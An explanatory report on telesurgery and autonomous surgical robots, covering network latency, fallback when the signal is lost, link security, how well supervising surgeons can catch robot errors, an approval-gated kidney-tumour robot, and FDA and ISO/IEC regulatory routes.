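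The researchers designed the trial to show that the success rate of telesurgery was no more than 10 percentage points below that of local surgery. They expected about 98% of local operations to succeed, so telesurgery could have met this standard with a true success rate of just over 88%. A trial with a smaller margin needs more patients. A standard formula gives the number in each group as roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d², where p is the expected success rate and d is the margin. With p = 0.98 and d = 0.1, this gives 31 patients, close to the 34 the researchers planned after allowing for withdrawals. A margin of one percentage point would have required about 3,100 patients in each group.

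The published telesurgery score of 36 successes out of 36 includes statistical estimates for the four patients who withdrew. The other 32 operations all succeeded, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%. The surgical teams judged their own success, but they used criteria set in advance and kept video records. The researchers included staff of Edge Medical, the robot's manufacturer.

The trial is good evidence that expert surgeons can perform these two operations over an excellent network, but it is less informative about slower links. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports five operations from Shanghai on patients in Kuwait, 7,000 km away, with an average round trip of 167 milliseconds. None had technical problems or complications, but five operations are too few to rule out a failure rate of 45%. Even with an average latency of 12 milliseconds, one of five operations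 in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* had to switch away from the remote console.

### Toumai and the trials in Florida

Chen (2026), in *Milestones for China's medical AI as robot wins EU nod*, reported in June that Toumai, a teleoperated robot made by the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot, had received EU clearance. In the United States, surgeons are using Toumai for telesurgery in a study under an investigational device exemption, through which the FDA permits research on a device without approving it for sale for that use.

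On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel, a urologist at the AdventHealth hospital group, used a robot to remove the prostate of a 66-year-old man 35 miles (56 km) away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes it as the first operation of its kind between two American hospitals and reports that the patient was doing well afterwards. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) says the researchers are tracking patients' results, network performance, alarms, cybersecurity and fallback procedures. AdventHealth cautioned that one case cannot show how the system performs in general.

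The FDA-permitted research began over a much longer link in June 2025, when Patel operated from Florida on a man in Luanda, Angola, nearly 7,000 miles (11,000 km) away. In an account of the project, Patel says the team in Angola watched for problems but none arose. Patel's team planned to complete ten operations and then report the results. AdventHealth's *Dr. Vipul Patel Completes 21,000th Surgery* announced that the team had finished all ten.

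Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes at least 110 milliseconds to travel from Florida to Angola and back. Better equipment could not bring the delay below the 100-millisecond limit that Nankaku and colleagues recommend. The ten operations show that surgeons can work beyond that limit, but without detailed results it is unclear how much harder the delay made the work.

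### What should the robot do when the signal stops?

If commands stop arriving, the simplest response is to freeze the instruments inside the patient. The motors hold the arms in place, and an interlock should switch off any electric current so that the instrument stops burning tissue. But the patient keeps breathing, and a gripper locked onto tissue can tear it as the body moves. A safe hold would therefore limit how hard the arms resist being pushed. It would also have to depend on the task, because a robot can usually let go of a piece of bowel but not of a bleeding artery.

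A backup line can prevent the stop. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* describes tests in which researchers connected a robot through two lines and interrupted the communication during tasks on models and live pigs. The interruptions had almost no effect on the picture, and the robot kept working, though the tests involved only a few operators and animals.

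Two lines are much safer than one only if they rarely fail together. Suppose each line fails in 1 operation in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both lines fail in 1 operation in a million. But if 5% of failures affect both lines, perhaps because the cables share a trench or a power supply, both fail in about 1 operation in 20,000. A second line also doesn't protect against faults in the robot or the cables around it, such as the cable crushed in the Chinese trial.

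The usual fallback for such faults is a second surgeon. In Wang and colleagues' trial, each patient's operating room had a second console from which a local surgeon could take over. None of the 32 telesurgeries needed it, so the trial provides no evidence about how well the handover works in an emergency.

Software could also help surgeons cope with a long delay. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* tested a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings that predicts movements before the delayed picture arrives. At a delay of 600 milliseconds, surgeons tore the tissue in 2 of 15 stitches without the software and in none with it. At 900 milliseconds, they tore it in 7 of 15 without the software and 3 of 15 with it. Even if each stitch were independent, a difference as large as the one at 900 milliseconds would occur by chance about a quarter of the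 time. The software also improved an overall score of stitch quality, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it helped.

With partial autonomy, software at the bedside could keep the camera steady or finish placing a stitch while the link was down. The M7 robot inserted a needle by itself in the undersea tests. But the distant surgeon would be unable to supervise the robot or stop it until the link returned. Letting it finish a movement already under way might be reasonable if a local surgeon were watching, but letting it start to cut would be much harder to justify.

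### A stall of 3.7 minutes

An operation on a pig shows that a surgical robot can lag behind the surgeon's commands even when the network is fast. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) built a surgeon's console from two ordinary robot arms for about $5,500. After 18 minutes of practice in a simulator, a veterinarian used it to handle and dissect a live pig's gallbladder, and the team completed the rest of the operation conventionally. A dedicated cable connected the console to the robot, and messages made the round trip in an average of 0.3 milliseconds. The instrument still lagged about 230 milliseconds behind the commands, almost entirely because of the controller on the patient's side.

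During the 32.5 minutes of robotic work, the instruments' position readings froze for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software. The console kept sending commands throughout, with no gap longer than 20 milliseconds, so a connection check would not have detected the fault. A frozen reading can look like an instrument that is holding still. To detect this fault, a monitor would have to check that each reading is new, as well as that data are arriving.

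Kim and colleagues reported the stall but excluded it from their analysis of movement, which covered 28.4 minutes. That was reasonable for measuring how closely the instrument followed the operator's hand, because the frozen readings contained no information about movement. They also correctly state that no interruption came from the console, which they had designed. But the system as a whole was available for only about 89% of the robotic part of the operation, whereas counting only the analysed minutes would give 100%.

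One stall in 32.5 minutes is too little data for a precise failure rate. If stalls occur at random, the 95% interval for the average time between them runs from about 6 minutes to 21 hours. Leaving out such stalls across many operations could make an unreliable robot appear faultless. Wang and colleagues were stricter and counted the crushed cable as a failure, although the patient was not yet asleep. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the quality of movement while the system works and, separately, the length and cause of every interruption.

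In the pig study, when the operator released control to reposition a hand, the right instrument usually stayed within 1 mm of its position. In 4 of 46 releases, it moved between 2.6 and 17.8 mm, because the system did not actively hold a released instrument against outside forces. When the operator took control again, the software matched the hand's new position to the instrument's current one, so the instrument did not jump. These measurements excluded releases during the stall, when a smooth restart would have mattered most. The pig showed no abnormal signs in the following week.

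### Keeping intruders out

A link to a surgical robot has to be secure as well as fast. Authentication confirms that commands come from the approved console and an authorised user. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data, and integrity checks detect commands altered in transit. Time stamps or sequence numbers let the robot reject old commands that an attacker has recorded and resent. None of these measures prevents an attacker from blocking the connection, so the response to an attack also depends on the safe hold and the surgeon at the bedside.

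Testers therefore have to check more than whether the encryption is on. Starting with a phantom, they can try to connect an unapproved console, alter or repeat commands, and overload the line. They should record whether the robot rejects the commands, how quickly it reaches a safe state and whether staff receive a clear alarm. The security measures also need to be running during latency tests, because they add processing time.

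The Shanghai–Kuwait team used enhanced cybersecurity and recorded no threats in its five operations, so they don't show how the system would respond to an attack. People disagree about how much testing regulators should require. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on surgical robots.

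### Who is in charge at each end?

The distant surgeon performs the operation, but a team beside the patient gives the anaesthetic, places the instruments through the body wall, changes them and watches for problems. In the Chinese trial, an assistant surgeon and an instrument nurse worked at the bedside, and separate teams planned the operation and monitored the equipment. The local and remote teams also consulted before each operation. In Florida, Marcio Moschovas, a surgeon who co-led the study, was with the patient. In Kuwait, a surgeon experienced in robotic operations stood by with clear criteria for taking over.

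Those criteria matter because two surgeons with the same controls can each assume that the other will act. Before the operation, the team needs to agree on who can stop the robot, what delay or loss of picture requires a switch, and who leads afterwards. The person watching the network also needs a display that makes problems obvious. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* describes a monitoring system that researchers built for this purpose because the ping command is awkward for surgeons and nurses to use.

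Under Patel's principles for telesurgery, patients should explicitly consent to the remote arrangement and to the teams involved. Liability should be clearly divided among the two surgical teams, the hospitals, the manufacturer and the telecommunications company. Otherwise, a patient injured while the connection was lost could struggle to establish who was responsible.

The main purpose of telesurgery is to treat people who live far from a specialist. It is safest with an experienced robotic surgeon standing by at the patient's hospital, but a hospital that has one has less need of a distant surgeon. A remote hospital might instead have a general surgeon who can control bleeding and finish by conventional surgery. The randomised trial and the Kuwait operations did not test that arrangement. Their good results depended on having an expert in the room, even though the expert never had to take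 over.

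## Can a supervising surgeon catch the robot's mistakes in time?

Like telesurgery teams, developers of autonomous robots rely on an expert in the room who can take over. Axel Krieger of the SRT-H team suggests in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that a surgeon tired late in the day could watch the robot do parts of an operation and intervene if necessary. On this view, the robot can be imperfect because the surgeon will catch its mistakes.

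The more often a robot would injure patients on its own, the larger the share of those injuries a supervising surgeon must prevent to keep patients safe. If the robot alone would injure a share p of patients, and the surgeon prevents a share c of those injuries, the final injury rate is p(1 − c). Burns and colleagues found an injury rate of 0.28% for human surgeons. To match that rate, a surgeon supervising a gallbladder robot would have to prevent 72% of the injuries if p is 1%, and 94% if p is 5%. The experiments on STAR, SRT-H and the rabbit robot did not measure what share of injuries a supervising surgeon prevents.

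### How long does it take to step in?

To stop a mistake, the surgeon has to notice it, decide to intervene, and operate a control. The robot then has to come to rest. The surgeon prevents the harm only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) < d / v,

where d is the distance from the instrument to the tissue at risk when the mistake begins, and v is the instrument's speed.

Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, measured how quickly people react when they have almost nothing to decide. Forty-seven eye surgeons and medical students looked through a microscope and released a switch when a green light came on. They took an average of 318 milliseconds by hand and 329 by foot. A foot pedal then took another 64 milliseconds to spring back, compared with 9 for a small joystick. The participants knew the light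 would appear within 15 seconds, and the software discarded any reaction slower than half a second, so the averages exclude serious lapses of attention.

In *A surgical instrument motion measurement system for skill evaluation*, keyhole scissors moved at an average of 28.3 mm per second during training. A robot moving its scissors at that speed would reach an artery 6 mm away in 0.21 seconds, before a typical surgeon could release a switch, even if the surgeon were expecting the mistake. At 2 mm per second, the scissors would take 3 seconds to reach the artery.

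A surgeon supervising a robot is not waiting for a signal to take over. The best measurements of how long people take to resume control come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The studies' average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The design of the controls also affects the time. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers took about 8 seconds with an ordinary method and 4.4 with an interface that guided them by touch.

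The table shows how far an instrument would travel in these times if it moved at a constant speed and then stopped instantly. The time in the second row is the reaction time for a hand switch plus the average delay of the failure alarm that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Time before the robot stops | Basis | Distance at 2 mm/s | Distance at 28.3 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 s | Releasing a hand switch at an expected light | 0.6 mm | 9 mm |
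| 1.3 s | Alarm delay plus the same reaction | 2.6 mm | 37 mm |
| 2.72 s | Average driver takeover | 5.4 mm | 77 mm |
| 8 s | Drivers without touch guidance | 16 mm | 226 mm |

The driving times probably overstate how long a surgeon needs to simply stop a robot, because the surgeon only has to press a button, while a driver has to resume steering. They are a better guide to emergencies in which stopping is not enough, such as a bleeding artery. Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who had no need to hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. It also notes that a quick takeover may be unsafe because the driver may not yet understand the situation.

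Slowing the robot down gives the supervisor more time to intervene. Krieger told Science Friday that his team ran SRT-H "quite slow" for this reason. But *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that slowing a machine to match human supervision also removes some of its value. In surgery, a slower robot can keep the patient under anaesthetic, or an organ's blood supply clamped, for longer.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

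These calculations assume that the surgeon is paying attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes the skills they need for it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument and later research on over-trust. People pay less attention to a task once a machine is handling it, and they can come to trust the machine more than its reliability justifies.

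*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes research in which people missed a larger share of an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable. In the formula above, c may therefore fall as p falls. A supervisor who catches 90% of an unreliable prototype's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of the finished product's.

Direct evidence from surgeons supervising autonomous robots is scarce, but experiments in other parts of medicine show how strongly a machine's suggestion can influence an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when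 the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Surgeons can also be too ready to accept a machine's reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study in which cardiac surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then could revise their ratings after seeing expert answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. Both experiments concerned advice, and a radiologist can look at an image again before deciding. A surgeon watching a robot move an instrument may have a second or two to react.

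Familiarity with a robot can also delay intervention. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched mobile robots run into difficulties and chose when to step in. Experienced users gave the robot more time to solve the problem than novices did, who relied on obvious signs such as the robot getting stuck. Waiting is sensible when a robot usually recovers. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, so stopping it at every error would repeatedly interrupt the operation. But a supervisor who has learned to wait may also wait when the robot is about to cut the wrong tube.

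### Taking over halfway through

After stopping the robot, the surgeon may have to finish the operation. That requires knowing which clips are in place, what each instrument is holding and how the tissue has changed. A surgeon who has done every step already knows this, but a supervisor may have to work it out while the patient bleeds. Nagy and Haidegger warn that surgeons may lose track of the situation while a robot works, which would make it harder to take over.

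In the rabbit study, the surgeon finished the fourth operation by hand, but taking over was easy because the policy had not yet moved the instruments. The surgeon was also selecting each phase of the operation, which gave them a reason to keep following it that they would not have with a more autonomous robot.

Supervisors may also lose practice. Suppose a surgeon supervises 200 gallbladder removals a year and has to take over the clipping in 1% of them. The surgeon would place clips by hand in only two operations a year, probably the most difficult ones. Nagy and Haidegger consider skill loss especially risky when failures are rare. Trainees might never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who follows step-by-step prompts can complete a procedure without learning how to manage its failures.

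These concerns are reasonable, but they rest mainly on experience with other kinds of automation. Robots do not yet perform enough soft-tissue surgery to show how quickly surgeons' skills would decline. In their review of autonomous surgery, Khanna and colleagues recommend training surgeons to recognise a robot's errors and take over, and establishing protocols for switching to open or manual surgery.

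### A kidney-tumour robot that waits for approval

A supervising surgeon cannot see some mistakes as they happen. In a partial nephrectomy, surgeons try to remove a kidney tumour together with a surrounding layer of healthy tissue, called the margin, and leave the rest of the kidney in place. If a cut strays into the tumour, the surgeon may not know until a pathologist examines the removed tissue hours or days later. By then, cancer cells may have spilled or been left in the patient.

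In September 2026, Krieger's laboratory and its partners presented a robot that addresses this problem by requiring approval before it cuts. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, tested it on phantoms modelled on four patients' scans. They cast the kidneys in a hydrogel of water and polyvinyl alcohol, which conducts electricity, so the robot could cut it with an electrified needle, as surgeons cut tissue. The tumours contained barium sulphate, which made them visible on scans after the operation. The phantoms were exposed, as in surgery through a large incision, and did not bleed.

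One robot arm carried a depth camera and the needle, and the other carried a vacuum gripper. The robot first cut a ring around the tumour, then gripped it and pulled it back while cutting underneath in steps of about 3 mm. Each cut followed the same procedure:

1. The camera recorded the shape of the visible surface.
2. A neural network estimated the position of the tumour and margin, including the parts hidden from the camera. It had learned from simulated cuts and deformations of that patient's kidney.
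3. Conventional software planned a cut that aimed to leave 6 mm of tissue around the tumour.
4. The supervisor saw the plan on a screen and either approved it or sent the robot back to scan again.
5. The robot made the approved cut.

The robot completed eight operations, two on each patient's kidney, making 77 cuts in total. Scans found no tumour on the outer surface of any removed piece. The margin's thickness differed from the 6 mm target by 1.6 mm on average. These operations relied on repeated scanning. When the robot scanned only once and assumed that the tumour moved rigidly with the gripper, all four attempts failed. It punctured the tumour in three, and the supervisor stopped the fourth because the needle came too close to the gripper.

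A surgeon using hand instruments also succeeded in all four attempts, averaging just under 4 minutes, compared with 12 for the robot. The surgeon removed less than half as much healthy kidney as the robot but cut closer to the tumour, with an average nearest distance of 0.57 mm, compared with 2.17 mm for the robot. The surgeon was not aiming for a 6 mm margin, so the comparison does not show which was more accurate. When surgeons perform partial nephrectomies on patients, they leave tumour at the edge in about 5.5% of cases. A robot with that failure rate would have a 64% chance of completing eight operations in a row without a failure.

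The results also depended on the people present. The supervisor rejected 20 plans and asked for new ones, eight times in a single operation. The robot carried out the other 77, so the supervisor rejected about one plan in five. The gripper lost its hold three times, and someone reattached it by hand. The robot never carried out the rejected plans, so it is unclear how many would have cut into the tumour.

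The supervisor rejected a plan when the network's picture of the kidney clearly differed from the real one because parts of the background had got into the camera data. Turning off a filter that removes stray points raised the average error in the tumour's position from 2.1 mm to 13.2 mm. A person could probably spot a 13 mm error on the screen, but a 4 mm error in the position of a hidden tumour would be much harder to spot, because the supervisor relies on the same network to show where the tumour is.

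### Four layers of interlocks

Plan approval was one of four safeguards that Kilmer and colleagues built into the robot:

- **Physical controls.** An assistant could block all outside commands from the robot's control panel, leaving the arms to hold their position. The assistant could also unplug the needle to cut off its current.
- **A software stop.** The supervisor could shut down the program that controlled the arms. A watchdog in the robot's own controller would then begin a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 for the gripping arm.
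- **Speed limits.** The arms could move at up to 60 mm per second in free space, 5 near tissue and 2 while cutting.
- **Plan approval.** The cutting arm could not begin a planned cut until the supervisor approved it.

Kilmer and colleagues calculate that the limit on cutting speed gives the supervisor about 3 seconds to react, because the needle takes that long to cross a 6 mm margin. The supervisor could have less time, because the average cut came within 2.17 mm of the tumour at its nearest point, and the needle would cross that distance in about 1.1 seconds at the same speed. Part of the tumour's edge was also hidden from the supervisor, who might not know that the needle was approaching it.

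The software stop halted the arms but left the current on, so a stationary needle could keep burning tissue until the assistant unplugged it. The rabbit robot's interlock handled this better by automatically blocking the current unless all its conditions held. Kilmer and colleagues describe plan approval as the main safeguard against unintended cuts, which makes sense because it is the only one of the four safeguards that gives a person time to think.

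*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that people should oversee software agents mainly by specifying and inspecting their work, because live monitoring is unreliable. This approach has limits in surgery, where bleeding can make an approved plan obsolete within seconds. A surgeon who approves dozens of good plans may also start approving them without looking closely.

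### Announcements, limits and alarms

A robot can also announce its next step. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that SRT-H could say it was about to clip the artery, and the surgeon could tell it to clip the duct first. During training, the policy learned from such spoken corrections. The magazine calls the robot STAR but describes the SRT-H experiment.

If the robot announces each step before it moves, the surgeon has a chance to stop a wrong step. The announcement helps less when the step is right but the robot is aiming at the wrong place. For example, the robot would still announce "clip the artery" if the clip applier were heading for the bile duct. Also showing the intended target on the screen would let the surgeon check both the step and the target.

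Programmed limits work without anyone's attention. For example, the AquaBeam cannot cut outside the boundary the surgeon has drawn, and the rabbit robot had a 5 mm limit on pivot error. Forbidden zones are harder to maintain in soft tissue because they have to move with the organ, and the software has to recognise the organ correctly. If it mistakes the bile duct for the artery, it will protect the duct instead of the artery.

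Force can also serve as a warning. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) describes the Steady Hand robot for eye surgery, which a surgeon moves directly and which pushes back in proportion to the force at the instrument's tip. An autonomous robot could instead stop at a fixed force, but engineers would first need agreed force limits, which the START panel found were lacking.

Alarms can direct the surgeon's attention to a problem if the software detects it. The software's own uncertainty is an unreliable basis for an alarm in image analysis, as it is in robot control. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) notes that software for outlining structures in surgical images can remain confident even when degraded images make its outlines badly wrong. The monitor it proposes therefore also checks the image quality, the shape of the outlines and whether they change plausibly over time.

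Huang and colleagues set their monitor's alarm threshold without using any examples of failure. For each task, they recorded the monitor's highest warning score in each of 19 successful runs and used the highest of those scores as the threshold. A new successful run similar to those 19 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm, because its peak score is no more likely than any other to be the highest of the 20. Runs on living tissue might not be similar enough for this limit to hold, since they used only simulated and synthetic tissue. On the physical robot, the average delay before an alarm ranged from 0.07 seconds for a lost grip on tissue to 1.7 seconds for a frozen camera.

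If failures are rare, even a good monitor's alarms will mostly be false. With the instrument camera, the monitor had a 95.6% detection rate and a 2.5% false-alarm rate. At those rates, about 28% of alarms would be real if the robot failed in 1 step in 100, and fewer than 4% if it failed in 1 step in 1,000. A surgeon who has dismissed 25 false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one. Automatically pausing the robot at each alarm would avoid this, if pausing is safe at that point in the operation.

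### Should supervision be a condition of use?

When Science Friday asked whether the robot would work independently, Krieger answered, "Always surgeon supervision." Supervision is worth requiring because a surgeon can deal with events missing from the training data, and can stop or finish an operation when the robot cannot. The kidney robot's supervisor rejected doubtful plans and prevented a possible collision. A supervisor who catches only half of the robot's mistakes still halves the number of injuries, as long as the supervisor doesn't cause new ones by intervening unnecessarily.

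All participants in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They also worried that surgeons would rely on the robot too much.

Critics argue that a nominal supervisor can make an unsafe robot look acceptable and then take the blame when it fails. They call this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which people assigned some blame to the surgeon even when an autonomous robot caused the harm and the surgeon had played no part in the decision. This blame could damage a surgeon's reputation whether or not the surgeon is legally liable.

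*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar problem in partly automated cars, where society expects people to stay constantly vigilant although the rules require little training and do not define their role clearly. Surgeons would receive more training, but it can't make them react quickly enough to keep up with an instrument moving at full speed.

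The two positions are compatible if a supervising surgeon has to be able to prevent harm as well as be present. The remaining disagreement is about evidence. A developer can fairly count on the surgeon to prevent some injuries if the surgeon has enough time, a clear view of the problem and recent practice at the task. If a mistake happens too fast for the surgeon to stop or can't be seen, the developer should have to show that the robot is safe without counting on the surgeon.

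### Testing the surgeon and robot together

Developers could measure supervision by making the robot fail on purpose. Nagy and Haidegger point out that handovers can start in two ways: the robot can ask for help, or the surgeon can take control. A test should cover both. On a phantom or ex vivo organ, researchers could make the robot aim at the wrong tube, lose its grip or receive a frozen image, without telling the surgeon when or whether this would happen. They could record the following:

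- the share of faults that the surgeon stops before harm occurs;
- the full range of times from the start of the fault to the robot's stop, and how far the instrument moves;
- how often the surgeon stops a robot that is working correctly;
- how well the surgeon completes the operation after taking over.

Researchers would also need to test the surgeon and the robot separately, to find out whether the pair does better than either alone. For decisions such as identifying the artery, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests a method from diagnostics. Researchers record the clinician's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision, then count how often the clinician corrects a mistake after seeing the machine's answer and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one.

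Faults have to be rare in these tests, or surgeons will watch more closely than in practice. That makes the tests long. To show with 95% confidence that surgeons catch at least 90% of faults, they would have to catch 29 in a row. If researchers staged a fault in 1 operation in 50, they would need about 1,450 operations. At 12 minutes each, the time the kidney robot took, that is 290 hours, or about 6 hours each for 50 surgeons.

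Six hours is too short for surgeons to lose skills or to develop the trust in a robot that builds up over months. Researchers could measure those effects by testing surgeons' manual skills before they start supervising robots and again a year later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who kept operating by hand.

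## What must regulators see before a patient is treated?

In the United States, a developer usually needs one permission from the FDA to try a surgical robot on patients and another to sell it. The FDA sets no standard number of successful trials for either. It asks for more evidence when a device could do more harm, so the amount depends largely on how the developer describes what the robot will do.

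### Permission for a first trial

A study of an unapproved device that could seriously harm patients needs an investigational device exemption, like the one that covers the Toumai telesurgery trials. The developer submits its bench and animal results, a risk analysis and a study plan. The FDA has 30 days to respond, and an ethics board at each hospital must also approve the study. The earliest studies usually begin with fewer than ten patients. Even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%, so these studies mainly look for unexpected problems, and patients' safety depends on the surgeon and other safeguards.

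Developers can ask for the FDA's opinion before they apply. Heather Agler, a deputy office director at the agency, told military medical researchers in August 2026 that written feedback usually takes 70 days. Her presentation, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), lists bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, validation of the algorithm and tests with users as ways to address the risks that autonomy adds, such as a machine carrying out a mistake before anyone can interrupt it.

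### Three routes to the market

The FDA puts devices in three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). A surgical robot can reach the market by three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one in its intended use, technology and performance |
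| De Novo | The device is new, but its risk is low or moderate | General rules and special controls written for this type of device are enough to keep it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | The device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical evidence |

Most AI devices have taken the first route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mainly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. At least one of them, Moon Surgical's 510(k)-cleared Maestro, moves by itself during surgery. It uses machine learning to recognise instruments in the endoscope image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred.

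The maker of a robot that clips and cuts by itself would find the comparison much harder. It could point to a da Vinci as the existing device, since both robots place clips during gallbladder surgery. But a 510(k) is not available if the new technology raises different questions of safety, and a learned policy raises several, such as whether it will recognise the right tube and whether the surgeon can stop it in time. Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so that a class II device "may require PMA" (premarket approval).

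The likely route therefore depends on the task. A self-moving camera can take the same route as the Maestro. A robot that places one clip after a surgeon has approved the target might qualify for De Novo, if the FDA could write special controls that kept the risk moderate. A robot that removes a whole gallbladder after a single approval would probably need premarket approval, because an error could cause death or permanent injury and the surgeon would have few chances to prevent it.

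The first De Novo decision would matter to every later developer, because new devices could be compared with the one it authorized. Such comparisons work well for a clip applier, whose strength and dimensions an engineer can measure, but less well for learned policies. Two policies with the same purpose and similar networks can fail in different conditions because they learned from different recordings. The special controls would therefore have to require each new policy to pass its own tests on realistic tissue.

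### Why the FDA avoids the word "robot"

The FDA was already using the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" when it announced a public workshop in the Federal Register's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015). IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), the international safety standard for these machines, explains in its introduction that regulators objected to "robot" because it implied that the machine, rather than the surgeon, was performing the operation. The committee therefore chose "robotically assisted surgical equipment", on the understanding that the surgeon always keeps some control or supervision.

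The wording also reflects the limits of the FDA's power. US law gives the agency authority over devices but generally not over the practice of medicine. State boards license doctors, and hospitals decide which operations each surgeon may perform. Once a device is legally on sale, a surgeon can usually use it for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed.

In 2019, the FDA issued a warning after surgeons began using teleoperated robots for mastectomy and other cancer operations, which it had not cleared the robots to perform. Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically-assisted surgical devices* reports that the agency also called for safeguards in studies, such as rules for stopping early, and urged hospitals and manufacturers to set up patient registries. It did not forbid surgeons to perform the operations. Similarly, if the FDA cleared an autonomous robot only for gallbladders with ordinary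 anatomy, a surgeon could still use it on a patient whose duct and artery crossed.

A more autonomous robot makes the division of authority harder to maintain. If the robot decides which tube to cut, it is doing work for which a person would need a medical licence. A device regulator can test whether the robot usually chooses correctly, but no state board examines it, and no hospital committee can ask it to explain a bad result. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people want to regulate generative AI as something closer to a health-care provider than a device. For surgical robots, a simpler solution would be to make the surgeon's role a condition of clearance and build it into the machine, because a printed instruction to supervise is much easier to ignore. Kilmer and colleagues built it into their kidney robot, which could not cut without approval.

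### Hazard analysis

Developers organise much of the evidence in a submission around ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Developers state what the device is for, list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate each risk, reduce those that are too high, and judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The work continues after the device goes on sale, because reports from hospitals can show that an estimate was wrong.

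With an imaginary gallbladder robot, blood might cover the tissue, causing the policy to misidentify the bile duct as the cystic duct and the robot to clip it. Under the standard, the developer should first try to remove the danger through design, then add protective measures such as an interlock, and rely on warnings and training only for any risk that remains.

Suppose the policy aims at the wrong tube in 1 operation in 100, and a surgeon who must approve each target catches 90% of these mistakes. The robot would then injure about 1 patient in 1,000, or 0.1%, compared with the 0.28% that Burns and colleagues found for human surgeons. ISO 14971 gives the developer a way to set out this argument but does not supply the numbers, so a hazard table filled with guesses can look as complete as one based on trials. Supporting the 1-in-100 error rate would take about 300 operations without a wrong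 choice, and supporting the 90% catch rate would take 29 deliberately staged mistakes, all caught.

### Software and usability

IEC 62304 covers how developers write, test and maintain medical software. It has three classes, based on the worst injury a fault could cause despite safeguards outside the software. Software that controls a cutting instrument would normally be in class C, which covers possible death or serious injury and requires the most detailed documentation. Developers divide the software into parts, set requirements for each part and check that it meets them.

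This suits the program that stops a robot's arm when the pivot error reaches 5 mm, but it suits a neural network poorly, because no particular group of the network's adjustable numbers is responsible for recognising the bile duct. An engineer can confirm that the network runs correctly on the computer and still not know whether it will identify the right tube. The training recordings determine much of the network's behaviour, so a reviewer needs to know which organs they came from, who made them and which cases the team left out.

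A third standard, IEC 62366-1, covers mistakes that people make because of a device's design. The developer identifies the tasks in which such a mistake could cause harm, improves the controls through repeated trials, and finally has typical users test the device. The FDA's guidance suggests at least 15 people from each group of users, which is enough to find a confusing button but not to show that surgeons will reliably stop a faulty robot. Even if all 15 surgeons stopped it in time, the true failure rate could still be 18%. Surgeons in a short test are also likely to be more alert than those supervising their 200th routine operation.

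### The standard for surgical robots

IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023, adds requirements for surgical robots to the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It applies to machines that place or move instruments inside the body, from the da Vinci to bone-milling robots. Kiyoyuki Chinzei, who led the project, explains the contents in a paper based on the draft. According to Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, two requirements are central:

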